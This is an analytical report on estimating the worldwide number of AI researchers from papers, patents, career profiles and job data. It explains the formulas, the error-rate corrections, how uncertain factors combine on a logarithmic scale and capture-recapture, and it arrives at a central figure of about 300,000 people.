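Researchers have measured authors per paper fairly well. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found that the average rose from 2.1 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2021 across 41 AI conferences and 139 journals. For 2020 to 2024, Li and colleagues found averages ranging from 4.5 at general AI conferences to 5.1 at conferences on the web and information retrieval. The formula should use the mean because a median would not reflect the extra people on papers with very long author lists, such as one from 2022 with 100 authors.

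Papers per author is much harder to find, because calculating it requires the number of distinct authors, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. In practice, the analyst has to take it from a smaller sample in which someone has already worked out which names refer to the same person. The table uses 4.5 authors per paper for the five conferences and 4.2 for the other sources. It tries several values for papers per author.

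| Source of the 2024 paper count | Papers | Authors at 1 paper each | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coakley and colleagues, five conferences | 12,026 | 54,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Ellis, Dimensions database | 60,000 | 252,000 | 168,000 | 126,000 | 84,000 |
| Stanford HAI, OpenAlex | 258,000 | 1,080,000 | 722,000 | 542,000 | 361,000 |
| China Daily, Fudan white paper | 954,500 | 4,010,000 | 2,670,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,340,000 |

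Doubling the number of papers per author from 1.5 to 3 halves every estimate. Raising the number of authors per paper from 4.2 to 5.1, its full measured range, increases the estimates by only 21%. Most of the uncertainty within each row therefore comes from the number of papers per author.

The papers-per-author term must count a joint paper once for each of its authors. In the example, dividing 100 papers by 250 people gives 0.4 papers per person. With that figure, the formula would give 1,000 authors, four times too many. The term must also cover the same papers and years as the rest of the formula, so a radiologist with ten medical papers and one AI paper counts as having one paper.

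Growth rates are easier to estimate than totals. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that growth in the number of publishing authors accounts for nearly all the growth in papers on arXiv, at ICLR and in the computer science database DBLP. If the same is true of OpenAlex, the 6.3% rise in AI publications that Stanford HAI reports for 2024 implies about 6% more authors. But if papers and authors grow at the same rate while author lists get longer, the average author must be on more papers. Combining a recent figure for authors per paper with an old one for papers per author would therefore overstate the number of people.

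### The AI Index's authors and inventors

Stanford HAI counts AI authors and inventors using data from Zeki, which identifies individuals directly, so there is no need to estimate the number of people from the number of papers and patents. The count totals about 523,000 people across 21 countries, including 220,520 in the US. China is not among the countries listed.

The charts label these people "top" AI authors and inventors, but the group is too large to be an elite. The formula also suggests that many of them aren't current authors. US papers made up 7.3% of Stanford HAI's publications in 2024, or 12% if papers with no known country are split among countries in the same proportions as the rest. The 12% estimate gives about 31,000 papers and 130,000 authorships. Even if every co-author worked in the US and nobody published twice, about 90,000 of the 220,520 people would have published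 no AI paper that year. They may have older papers, since Zeki's data go back to 2010, or have produced patents, datasets or models instead. Zeki may also use a wider definition of AI.

Zeki's list is probably too short for some countries. It has 5,960 people in South Korea and 6,280 in Japan, fewer than the 9,980 in Switzerland, yet Zhou and colleagues place Japan among the six most prolific countries in AI research. South Korea had about 7,400 AI patents granted in 2024 (14.3 per 100,000 inhabitants), more than the number of people Zeki lists there. One inventor can hold several patents, but a patent often names several inventors, so the list probably misses many people in South Korea.

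Leaving out China matters far more. Stanford HAI's data for 2024 have about 2.4 times as many Chinese papers as American ones. If researchers were in the same proportion, China would add about 540,000 people and roughly double the total. This is only a rough estimate, because Zeki might not find Chinese researchers as easily as American ones.

### Why Digital Science counts fewer people

Digital Science counted 30,000 active AI researchers in China, and fewer in the US, the UK and Europe combined, in a 2025 report by its chief executive, Daniel Hook. Zeki's figures for the US, the UK and the eight EU countries on its list add up to about 375,000, at least twelve times Digital Science's total for the US, the UK and Europe.

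Part of the gap comes from the paper counts. Ellis reports that Hook found 60,000 AI publications in 2024, less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's total. Dimensions is a very large database, so the smaller number probably reflects a stricter definition of AI. Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence*, a separate analysis for Digital Science, defined AI with the Fields of Research classification, which sorts papers by academic field. If Hook did the same, a paper on reading X-rays with AI could have been counted under medicine instead of AI.

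The rest of the gap probably comes from what counts as "active". Hook's report gives China more than 40% of the world's citations in AI. If China also wrote 40% of the 60,000 papers, it published about 24,000, with roughly 100,000 authorships. That averages 3.4 papers per person in one year across 30,000 researchers, or a little less after removing foreign co-authors. This high average suggests that Hook left out people with only one or two papers. Zeki's count appears to include people who published little or did so years ago.

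Digital Science's figure is therefore closer to the number of people who regularly publish AI research, while Zeki's is closer to the number with any visible AI output since 2010. Comparing Digital Science's 30,000 researchers in China with Zeki's 220,520 in the US would make China look like a minor AI power, the opposite of what Digital Science found.

### What patents add

Patents name people in companies that rarely publish papers. Patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, using data from the European Patent Office. The same formula can be used to count inventors from patents, but it needs separate averages for inventors per patent and patents per inventor.

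Including inventors would raise China's share of the total. China has 74% of AI patents and the US has 12%, a ratio of about six to one, compared with 2.4 to one for papers. But patent laws differ between countries, and patent counts are a poor guide to influence. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19% of American ones, and US patents receive more than half of all citations to AI patents.

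Many inventors on AI patents also wouldn't count as AI researchers under a strict definition. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power, so many of the people behind them are probably turbine engineers who use machine learning. One of Stanford HAI's examples of an AI patent covers a system that predicts where fires or floods will threaten infrastructure.

### Company staff and conference attendance

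Author counts miss some company researchers, and patents reveal only some of those, because some companies keep their work secret. Companies account for 11.5% of AI publications with a known affiliation, according to Stanford HAI. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number with only company authors fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies may be publishing less of their best work, though university papers may also have become more popular. Either way, the number of company authors can fall while the number of company researchers rises.

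Conference attendance offers a weak check on author counts. The major AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 attendees in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS. This total counts people once for each conference they attended, so the number of different people lies between 26,380 (if everyone who attended another conference also attended NeurIPS) and 101,000 (if nobody attended more than one). The figures include recruiters and students who have never published, and they miss many authors who stay at home because of cost or visas. Stanford HAI also warns that online attendance is hard to measure. The range is compatible with the table's 18,000 to 54,000 authors for the five conferences, but it can't test the broader counts, because most of the papers behind them appeared elsewhere.

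## Counting AI specialists from career profiles and job data

Career profiles and job advertisements cover many of the company staff whom counts of paper authors miss. But people write their own profiles, and AI specialists are rare among the millions of workers an analyst has to search. Totals from these sources vary even more than totals from papers, from under 10,000 for the whole world to nearly 28 million for the United States alone.

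### The world estimates of 2017 to 2019

In 2017 Element AI, a Montreal startup, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the expertise to create machine-learning systems. That December the Chinese internet company Tencent put the world's AI talent at 200,000 to 300,000 people. Element AI raised its estimate to 22,000 in February 2018. Late that year Diffbot, a Californian company that collects data from the web, counted 720,325 people with machine-learning expertise.

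IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* explains how Element AI got such different numbers. The first came from a search for people who had been active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. For the second, the company searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a PhD since 2015, used a technical term such as "deep learning" in their profile, and listed coding skills such as Python or TensorFlow. Without the 2015 cutoff, the total was at most 90,000. The cutoff therefore excluded up to three-quarters of the people who met the other criteria, including anyone who finished a doctorate in 2014 and had worked in AI ever since.

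Tencent counted industry practitioners as well as researchers. Diffbot looked only for specialists in machine learning, which is one part of AI, but it searched far more widely. According to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*, Diffbot's software read résumés, staff biographies, university directories, news articles, papers and GitHub pages in several languages, and people didn't need a PhD to be counted.

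| Estimate | People counted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Element AI, 2017 | Active at AI conferences in the past seven years | Under 10,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | PhD since 2015, AI terms and coding skills on LinkedIn | 22,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | The same, with a PhD from any year | At most 90,000 |
| Tencent, 2017 | AI researchers and industry practitioners | 200,000–300,000 |
| Diffbot, 2018 | Anyone with apparent machine-learning skills on the public web | 720,325 |

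IndustryWeek pointed out that Element AI's services were more attractive to companies that believed they couldn't hire their own specialists. Diffbot also had a commercial interest, since it sold access to the database it had searched. These interests don't show that either company's figures are wrong, but Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, doubted Diffbot's rankings. They credited the Indian company Tata with 2.5 times as many AI specialists as Apple and put IBM second in the world. "Anybody can say they have ML skills," Etzioni said in Axios' *AI talent is not monopolized quite yet*, and he called IBM's expertise "very limited".

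Element AI's next report, in 2019, found more than 36,000 specialists on LinkedIn, up 66% in a year. It also counted 22,400 authors at leading AI conferences in 2018, up only 19% from 2017, according to VentureBeat (2019). Some of the faster LinkedIn growth probably came from people adding AI to their profiles. Some may also have come from the search criteria. If Element AI kept the 2015 cutoff, a fourth year of graduates now qualified, which alone would add about a third to the count.

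### Occupation counts in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Computer and Information Research Scientists* that this occupation, which sounds close to "AI researcher", had 40,300 jobs in 2024. The occupation covers all of computing, including programming languages and hardware, so many of these scientists don't work on AI.

The category also seems to miss many AI researchers. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, software publishers employed only 2,900 people in this category and the industry that includes web search companies employed 1,160, compared with 9,890 in government. Technology companies probably report many of their AI researchers as software developers or data scientists. Universities employed just 1,980, most likely because professors are counted under teaching occupations. The true number of US AI researchers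 could therefore be higher or lower than 40,300.

At the other extreme, Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021), in *The U.S. AI Workforce*, gave CSET's first estimate of 14,024,750 people in 2018, or 8.9% of US workers. They counted everyone in 54 occupations because they wanted to know how many people could join an AI project with little extra training. They included graphic designers, for example, because some design interfaces for AI products. Only 4.8 million people were in the core technical group, which includes most computing and mathematical jobs. Another 4.4 million were in product roles such as project management and compliance, and 1.9 million were in commercial roles such as marketing.

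CSET repeated the count for 2022 and got 10.4% of the workforce, or roughly 16 million people. The 2026 count, using the same definition, was nearly 28 million. The occupations are unlikely to have grown by 70% in four years, so most of the increase probably comes from switching from a census survey, used for the earlier counts, to online profiles from the company Lightcast.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita calculated CSET's narrower count of 519,000 by multiplying the number of people in each occupation by the share of its job advertisements that described AI development. If 1,000 people work in an occupation and 30% of its advertisements are for AI development, the occupation adds 300 to the total.

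This method assumes that the mix of jobs people hold matches the mix employers advertise, which nobody has tested directly for AI roles. AI development made up about 0.8% of all US job advertisements in 2025 but, by CSET's estimate, only 0.3% of employment. Part of that difference is because employers advertise technical jobs more heavily than others. If they also advertise AI roles more heavily than other jobs in the same occupation, the estimate of 519,000 is too high. The estimate also includes many managers, such as vice presidents of engineering, so it overstates the number of people who do the technical work.

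### Searching 3.27 million résumés

*How much technical talent is there?* tries to count people with research-level skill directly. The researchers screened 2,121 organisations, kept the 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, and estimated how many of those organisations' 3,269,000 employees could do machine-learning research. The central estimate is 1,121 people, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165.

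Their definition requires a person to be able to train a model like the early language model GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, find out why a training run has failed, and put ideas from research papers into practice. Someone who only adapts existing models doesn't qualify.

Two reviewers rated 585 LinkedIn CVs by hand and found 153 experts and 432 non-experts. The researchers then used these CVs to test automatic methods and chose six. Three were keyword filters, which look for terms such as "research scientist" and reject profiles with terms such as "customer". The other three were language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4) that classified each CV as expert or non-expert. A statistical model combined the six results, taking into account that different methods can make the same mistakes. On the hand-rated CVs, the combination was right 89%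 of the time, better than any single method.

That figure probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers took their keywords from 421 of the same 585 CVs and chose the filters and language models that performed best on the full set. A method usually does worse on CVs that weren't used to build or select it.

The results also varied between language models far more than one would expect from the 89% figure. Given the same instructions, Claude accepted 17 people at Quantiphi, a US consultancy with 3,800 staff, while GPT-5 mini accepted 92 and Gemini 188.

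For the largest firms, the researchers had only the number of profiles that matched each keyword filter. They simulated individual answers from those totals, then halved the estimates because simulated figures had been too high at firms where they could compare them with real ones.

### Why rare skills are hard to count

The combined model correctly identified 79% of the experts among the hand-rated CVs (its sensitivity) and correctly rejected 92.6% of the non-experts (its specificity). These rates work well in a group where a quarter of the people are experts. Suppose, however, that an analyst applied a simple yes-or-no test with the same rates to all 3,269,000 employees, and that 1,121 of them really were experts:

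Rightly flagged: 0.79 × 1,121 = 886

Wrongly flagged: 0.074 × 3,267,879 = about 242,000

Only one in 274 flagged people would be an expert. The number of people flagged would be more than 200 times the number of experts, even though the test classifies most people correctly.

There is a standard correction for this. The flagged share consists of the experts whom the test catches and the non-experts whom it flags by mistake:

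flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.0742455. The formula gives 0.0002455 ÷ 0.716, or 0.0343%, which is 1,121 people.

The correction gives the right answer here because the example assumes the analyst knows the specificity exactly. If the true specificity were 92.7%, the same number of flags would imply 5,700 experts. At 92.5%, the formula would give minus 3,450. The researchers measured specificity on 432 people, so rating one CV differently would change the estimate by more than 10,000.

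Rating more CVs would be impractical, because cutting the standard error to about 450 people would require rating nearly 7 million non-experts, twice as many people as the firms employ. Checking a random sample of the flagged people by hand would take much less work. Multiplying the number of flagged people by the share who are correctly flagged, then dividing by the sensitivity, gives the number of experts. Errors in the sensitivity would still change the result, but only in proportion.

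### Error rates change with the population

The estimate of 242,000 wrong flags is based on the assumption that the test makes mistakes as often among ordinary employees as among the hand-rated CVs. The study's data suggest that it makes far fewer. Gemini wrongly accepted 74 of the 432 non-experts (17%), but it flagged only two of the 8,500 staff at Burberry, a fashion company that the researchers used for comparison. At a 17% error rate, it would have flagged about 1,450 of them.

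The hand-rated CVs were probably much harder to judge than a shop manager's. Some came from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where non-experts may work beside researchers and use the same vocabulary. Putting Burberry's two flags into the correction formula with Gemini's measured error rates gives an expert share of minus 32%. This impossible result shows that the error rates came from the wrong population.

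CSET's classifier for job advertisements shows the same effect. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita tested it on 108 advertisements, and the reported rates imply that it wrongly accepted seven of the 63 that weren't for AI development, or 11%. (Their results table swaps the sizes of the two groups, but the rates fit the numbers in the text.) At that error rate, the full dataset of 484.6 million advertisements would produce about 54 million false matches, but the classifier found only 1.6 million matches in total, so its error rate there can't be above about 0.3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would make nearly a third of the matches false, and a test on 108 advertisements is far too small to detect a rate that low.

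### How the study uses prior assumptions

*How much technical talent is there?* combines the evidence from each CV with a prior instead of using the correction formula. The prior is an assumption about how common experts are, made before looking at the CVs. The average prior ranges from 10% at firms with fewer than 100 employees to 0.1% at firms with more than 10,000.

The probability that a flagged person is an expert depends heavily on the prior. With the model's measured error rates, a flag is 10.67 times as likely for an expert as for a non-expert. The table treats the model as a single yes-or-no test, but the real model uses the whole pattern of six answers, so its probabilities vary more.

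| Employees | Prior share of experts | Chance that a flagged person is an expert | Chance that an unflagged person is an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100 | 10% | 54% | 2.5% |
| 100–1,000 | 5% | 36% | 1.2% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Over 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.02% |

The model can therefore treat the same CV as probably an expert's at a small consultancy and almost certainly a non-expert's at Accenture. Because of the prior, it can also estimate that a company has experts when none of the six methods flagged anyone there. For Supply Solutions, a Brazilian firm with 47,000 staff and no flags, the model's central estimate is three experts.

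The final estimate also depends on the evidence. A rough calculation from the firm sizes suggests that the priors alone imply about 5,700 experts, and the CVs and keyword counts lowered that to 1,121. But the choice of prior matters most at the 20 giant firms, which employ most of the people (over 3 million) and contribute 401 of the 1,121 experts. A prior of 1% instead of 0.1% could raise their contribution up to tenfold, to about 4,000. The study's interval allows for some uncertainty around each prior but gives almost no weight to a share as high as 1% at these firms.

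### Nine experts at Anthropic

The researchers also ran their method on well-known AI companies, and the results were far too low. For Anthropic, which had 2,000 staff on LinkedIn, the central estimate was nine experts, with an interval of 1 to 26. The researchers give two reasons. Their priors were designed for consultancies and assumed that 1% of Anthropic's staff, or 20 people, were experts. They also had no language-model ratings of Anthropic's CVs, so they simulated the ratings from keyword counts.

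The prior was probably the bigger problem, because the method also failed at companies where language models did read the CVs. For both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the prior was again 1%, or 65 people. The models accepted between 397 and 845 of OpenAI's 6,500 staff, but the final estimate was 96. At Google DeepMind, they accepted between 1,285 and 1,803 people, but the final estimate was 237.

The simulated answers may have a separate fault. At Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, 424 of 872 people matched the broadest keyword filter, but the model estimated zero experts, with an interval of zero to zero. The 5% prior for an organisation of that size would have given 44.

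These failures don't mean the consultancy estimate is equally far off, since experts really are rare in most consultancies. But the model would undercount a specialist research team inside a giant firm, as it did Anthropic, because it would give the team's members the same low chance of being experts as the firm's accountants. The 403 firms also include some that mainly develop AI, such as Yandex, Cohere and Mistral AI. These three account for 132 of the 1,121 experts, and the model may have undercounted them too.

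Eight consultancies completed a paid three-day research task, and three of them scored above 90%, which is independent evidence that at least some consultancies have the skills the researchers were looking for. These firms had applied and passed a selection process, so their results are weak evidence of how many experts the other firms employ. The study is good evidence that research-level skill is very rare in this industry, but the total could plausibly be several times higher or lower than 1,121.

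### Inflated and uninformative profiles

Self-descriptions can make the number of specialists look much larger than it is. At Tata Consultancy Services, 5,400 people matched one of the keyword filters, but the study estimates only 87 are experts, though its low prior accounts for part of that difference. To attract applicants, employers may also inflate job advertisements, including the duties that CSET relies on.

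Other profiles contain too little information for a keyword filter to match. A leading researcher who isn't looking for work, for example, may list only an employer and a vague title. Diffbot's chief executive, Mike Tung, told Xconomy that top academics and company experts were easier to find through other sources, because LinkedIn profiles commonly come from new graduates and jobseekers. LinkedIn searches may therefore overcount people with modest skills and undercount some of the strongest researchers.

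### Stale profiles

Profiles also go out of date when people change jobs. For the consultancy study, the researchers took current staff numbers from LinkedIn but bought the full CVs from a data company whose copies were sometimes older. LinkedIn listed 33 staff at VinAI Research in Vietnam, but Gemini accepted 44 people from the purchased CVs, so at least 11 of them weren't listed there on LinkedIn. The researchers discarded the language-model ratings only if the two sources' staff numbers differed by more than a factor of three, so smaller mismatches remained.

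Old profiles lead to an overcount at a shrinking company and an undercount at a growing one. If a company doubles its staff every year, a six-month-old copy of its profiles misses about 29% of its current staff. The leading AI research companies have grown quickly, so old data probably undercount their staff.

### Weak coverage of China

The largest gap in profile data is China. Element AI's search in 2018 found 9,010 qualified people in the United States and 413 in China, FactorDaily reported. If China had at least as many such people as the US, the search found them at less than a twentieth of the US rate. Element AI acknowledged that its data favoured Western, English-language sources.

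Newer and larger datasets still cover China poorly. The European think tank interface tracks more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide, but leaves out China's domestic workforce because of data limitations. The consultancy study searched for firms only in English and used LinkedIn to find their staff. It found 428 profiles for Megvii, a Chinese AI company, and estimated that seven were experts.

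People in China who use LinkedIn are probably more likely than other workers there to speak English, work for foreign companies or have studied abroad, so an analyst can't fill the gap in Chinese data by scaling up their profiles. A world total built from profiles needs a separate source for China, such as papers, patents or Chinese recruitment data.

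## Combining the sources into one estimate with a range

About 300,000 people do AI research as their main work in 2026. The true number could plausibly be from 120,000 to 750,000, because nobody counts these people directly and every estimate involves some guesswork.

### Fixing the question

The estimate is a headcount of people worldwide who spend at least half of their working time in 2026 producing new AI methods, systems or findings. It includes doctoral students and company researchers who never publish, but not occasional authors or AI practitioners.

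The estimate should combine sources that are unlikely to share errors. Papers and job advertisements are a good pair because misclassifying papers doesn't affect the job data. Zeki's list of AI authors and inventors would add less to a count of papers, since it also relies on published output.

### Estimating from papers

The paper-based estimate starts with the 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024. *Behind the Paper Explosion* gives the two averages needed to convert that count into a number of people. Computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv from 2023 to 2025 had an average of 4.75 authors, and each author appeared on an average of 2.36 papers a year.

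258,000 × 4.75 ÷ 2.36 = about 520,000 authors

This could be too low, because people who post on arXiv probably publish more often than other AI authors. It could also be too high, because nearly a quarter of the publications Stanford HAI counted are in repositories such as arXiv, and some of those probably duplicate journal or conference papers.

These publications are all in English, so the first adjustment is to add researchers in China who publish only in Chinese. If China has 29% of the authors, in line with its adjusted share of papers, that is about 150,000 people. We can only guess how many others publish only in Chinese. One for every two who publish in English would add 75,000 and bring the world total to 595,000.

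These figures are for 2024, so an estimate for 2026 has to include two more years of growth. AI publications grew by 6.3% in 2024, while the number of active authors in arXiv computer science grew by about 19% a year from 2021 to 2025. Over two years, those rates multiply the total by 1.13 or 1.41. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.26, which gives about 750,000 people who publish on AI in 2026.

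Many of these 750,000 people mainly do something other than AI research. About a third of the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025 had already posted there in 2021 or earlier. This established group is only a rough guide to who works mainly on AI, because it excludes new doctoral students who work on AI full time and includes people who work mainly in other fields. Applying the same share to the 750,000 gives about 250,000 people.

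The last step is to add company researchers who don't publish. Companies account for 11.5% of AI publications with a known affiliation. If each company author has two or three colleagues who do research but publish nothing, the total rises by about 30%, to 325,000.

### Estimating from jobs

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated that 519,000 people were developing AI systems in the United States in March 2026, so their figure needs no updating. But most of these people are practitioners or managers. If 10% mainly do research, the US has about 52,000 AI researchers. That is not far from the official count of 40,300 computer and information research scientists, although that category fits AI poorly. Adding a fifth for doctoral students, whose places are rarely advertised as jobs, gives about 62,000.

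The next adjustment is again for China, and the sources disagree on its size. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the UN's industrial development agency and Dongbi Data found 52,000 AI researchers in China and over 63,000 in the US, a ratio of about 0.8. Stanford HAI's data have 2.4 Chinese papers for every American one. The geometric mean of these two ratios is 1.4, which would mean 1.4 AI researchers in China for every one in the US.

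The same two sources also give ratios for the rest of the world. Peng puts the total in the UN and Dongbi study at nearly 200,000 researchers, which leaves about 1.35 outside the US and China for every one in the US. Stanford HAI's paper counts give a ratio of 4.9, and the geometric mean of the two is about 2.6. Adding the US (1), China (1.4) and the rest of the world (2.6) gives 5 times as many AI researchers as in the US alone, or about 310,000.

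The two estimates, 325,000 and 310,000, are closer than their inputs justify. If 20% of US developers did research instead of 10%, the job-based estimate would be 620,000. The estimates also aren't fully independent, because the ratios between countries come from published papers.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

The last steps of the paper-based estimate multiply three uncertain numbers. Suppose an analyst gives each one a range that has an 80% chance of containing the true value:

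| Factor | Low | Central | High | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who publish on AI in 2026 | 440,000 | 750,000 | 1,275,000 | Factor of 1.7 |
| Share who do AI research as their main work | 17% | 33% | 67% | Factor of 2 |
| Adjustment for researchers who don't publish | 1.08 | 1.3 | 1.56 | Factor of 1.2 |

Multiplying the three low values gives about 80,000, and multiplying the three high values gives 1.3 million. This range is too wide. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three true values fall below their low ends is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Usually, some factors are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

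Logarithms make the combined range easy to calculate because they turn multiplication into addition. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each uncertainty factor, squares it, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts back:

ln 1.7 = 0.53, ln 2 = 0.69, ln 1.2 = 0.18

√(0.53² + 0.69² + 0.18²) = 0.89

e^0.89 = about 2.4

Dividing and multiplying 325,000 by this factor gives a range of about 130,000 to 790,000. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, this is an 80% range, and 80,000 to 1.3 million is about a 96% range.

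A logarithmic scale also suits quantities that can't be negative. A share of 33% that could be wrong by a factor of two ranges from 17% to 67%, or 17 points down and 33 points up. A range of 33 points in both directions would wrongly include zero. Published estimates are often lopsided for this reason. The 80% interval in *How much technical talent is there?* extends 869 people below the central figure of 1,121 and 2,044 above it.

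An exact figure for the share of AI authors who do AI research as their main work would reduce the combined uncertainty from a factor of 2.4 to about 1.75. Knowing exactly how many researchers don't publish would hardly change it. A survey that asked a random sample of AI authors how they spend their time would therefore be more useful than another count of papers.

The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is only partly true here. A looser definition of an AI paper adds occasional authors, so it raises the number of authors and lowers the share who do AI research full time. These two errors partly cancel, so the real range may be a little narrower than the formula gives. Errors that pushed the result in the same direction would make the real range wider.

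### The combined estimate

The job-based estimate has an uncertainty factor of about 2.5, mostly because the share of developers who do research and the ratios between countries are uncertain. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 318,000, which rounds to 300,000. Keeping the factor of 2.5 for the combined estimate is safer than reducing it, because both estimates use papers and similar guesses about who counts as a researcher. This gives a range of 120,000 to 750,000. If the estimates were fully independent, averaging them would reduce the factor to about 1.9.

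One check on the low end is the 60,000 AI publications Ellis reports for 2024 under Digital Science's stricter definition. At two authors for every paper, that is 120,000 people. The high end would be right only if everyone in the central estimate of AI authors did AI research as their main work, or if companies employed far more unpublished researchers than the calculation assumes.

Frontier technical staff need a separate estimate because the leading companies rarely publish the size of their research teams. *How much technical talent is there?* uses language-model ratings to estimate that OpenAI had roughly 400 to 850 researchers in 2025 and Google DeepMind had 1,300 to 1,800. Stanford HAI studied more than 200 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Allowing for growth since then, ten leading companies averaging 1,000 people each would have 10,000 in total.

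| Group in 2026 | Low | Central | High | Reason for the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All researchers (FTE) | 12 million | 14 million | 16 million | The low value assumes no growth since 2023, and the central value assumes 4.4% a year. The high value adds 15% for researchers whom surveys miss. |
| People who publish on AI during the year (headcount) | 440,000 | 750,000 | 1.3 million | Papers per author, Chinese-language authors and growth since 2024 are all uncertain. |
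| People who do AI research as their main work (headcount) | 120,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 | Nobody has measured how many authors work mainly on AI or how many researchers never publish. |
| Frontier technical staff (headcount) | 4,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | The low value assumes ten companies with 400 people each, and the high value assumes twenty with 1,250 each. |

The groups don't fit perfectly inside one another. Some full-time AI researchers publish nothing, and some frontier engineers keep training runs going without doing research. The first row is also in full-time equivalents (FTE). If people whose main work is AI research spend 80% of their time on it, 300,000 of them equal 240,000 FTE, or a little under 2% of all researchers.

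### Estimating the people on neither list

An analyst with two lists of names, instead of just totals, can estimate how many people both lists miss. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second group to see how many have tags. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) applies the method to literature searches, to help researchers decide when to stop looking for more papers.

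As an invented example, suppose a list of conference authors has 12,000 AI researchers, a list from career profiles has 8,000, and 1,600 people are on both. Since 20% of the people on the career list are also on the conference list, the conference list probably covers about 20% of all AI researchers. The total is then 12,000 ÷ 0.2 = 60,000. In general:

N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of people on both, and N is the size of the whole population. The two lists together contain 18,400 different people, so the method implies that another 41,600 are on neither.

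As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the formula assumes independent samples in which every member of the population is equally likely to appear. Researchers rarely meet that condition. Someone well known is more likely both to speak at conferences and to have a detailed career profile. Suppose the true population is 60,000, including 12,000 prominent people, and the lists are the same sizes as before:

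| Group | People | On the conference list | On the career list | On both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent | 12,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Others | 48,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Total | 60,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 2,500 |

The formula now gives 12,000 × 8,000 ÷ 2,500 = 38,400, which is 36% too low. Prominent people make the overlap larger, so the lists seem to cover more of the population than they do. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct numbers, 12,000 and 48,000, but the analyst would need to know who is prominent. The bias also disappears if either list is a random sample of the whole population.

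The estimate is instead too high if people on one list are less likely to be on the other. For example, a list made up mostly of professors and a list of company staff would share few names. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If a fifth of the 1,600 shared names in the first example were missed because of different spellings, the estimate would rise from 60,000 to 75,000.

*About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) used this method to estimate how many documents Google Scholar covered, based on its overlap with Microsoft Academic Search in citations to 150 highly cited documents. Papers that cite well-known work may be easier for both search engines to find, which would make the estimate too low. The method is hard to apply to AI researchers mainly because most organisations publish totals without names.

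### How a count ages

A count goes out of date quickly in a fast-growing field. If the number of researchers grows by 20% a year, a two-year-old count has to be multiplied by 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2), and in less than four years the true number is twice the count. The number of people posting computer science papers on arXiv grew almost this fast, from about 156,000 in 2021 to about 309,000 in 2025.

A list of names goes out of date faster than a total. A list of everyone who posted a computer science paper in 2021 would include only 68,081 of the 2025 authors, or 22%. More than half of the people on that list posted no computer science paper in 2025, although some may have published elsewhere. An analyst can update an old total with a growth rate but has to find the new people to update a list.

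The growth rate has to describe the same group as the count. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose 38% at NeurIPS, from 15,671 to 21,575, and 60% at ICLR, from 7,262 to 11,603. These rates describe two popular conferences, and a paper rejected by one can be submitted to the other. Two years of growth at 60% would multiply a count by 2.6, compared with 1.13 at 6.3%, the growth rate of Stanford HAI's publication count.

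Cumulative counts have a different problem, because they keep growing even if the field shrinks. zhangxinyue describes China's AI research workforce as growing from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, or about 20% a year. But the underlying data contain only 14,786 papers worldwide for 2024. At 4.75 authors per paper, those papers list about 70,000 names, counting repeats, and China's share of papers over the decade was about a third, so they could hardly include 52,000 different people in China. The 52,000 figure therefore probably counts everyone who had appeared in the data since 2015, including people who have left research. The number of papers in the data fell by 13% in 2024.

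### Checking a published figure

A reader can catch most of the problems with a published figure by checking who it includes, what date it describes, whether it is a headcount or in FTE, whether it covers China and industry, and whether it can be traced to its source. The claim that China has 30,000 active AI researchers, more than the US, Britain and Europe combined, is a useful test case because news outlets have repeated it widely.

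| Check | Result for the claim |
| --- | --- |
| Who is included? | Ellis doesn't define "active" in Digital Science's announcement. The ratio of people to papers suggests that it means people who publish regularly. |
| What date? | The data end in 2024. City AM uses the word "now" in an article that also cites the 2025 NeurIPS conference. |
| Headcount or FTE? | Almost certainly headcount, like other counts based on publications. |
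| China and industry? | China is covered, but company researchers are covered only if they publish. |
| Can a reader trace it? | Yes, to a report by Digital Science's chief executive, based on the company's own database. |

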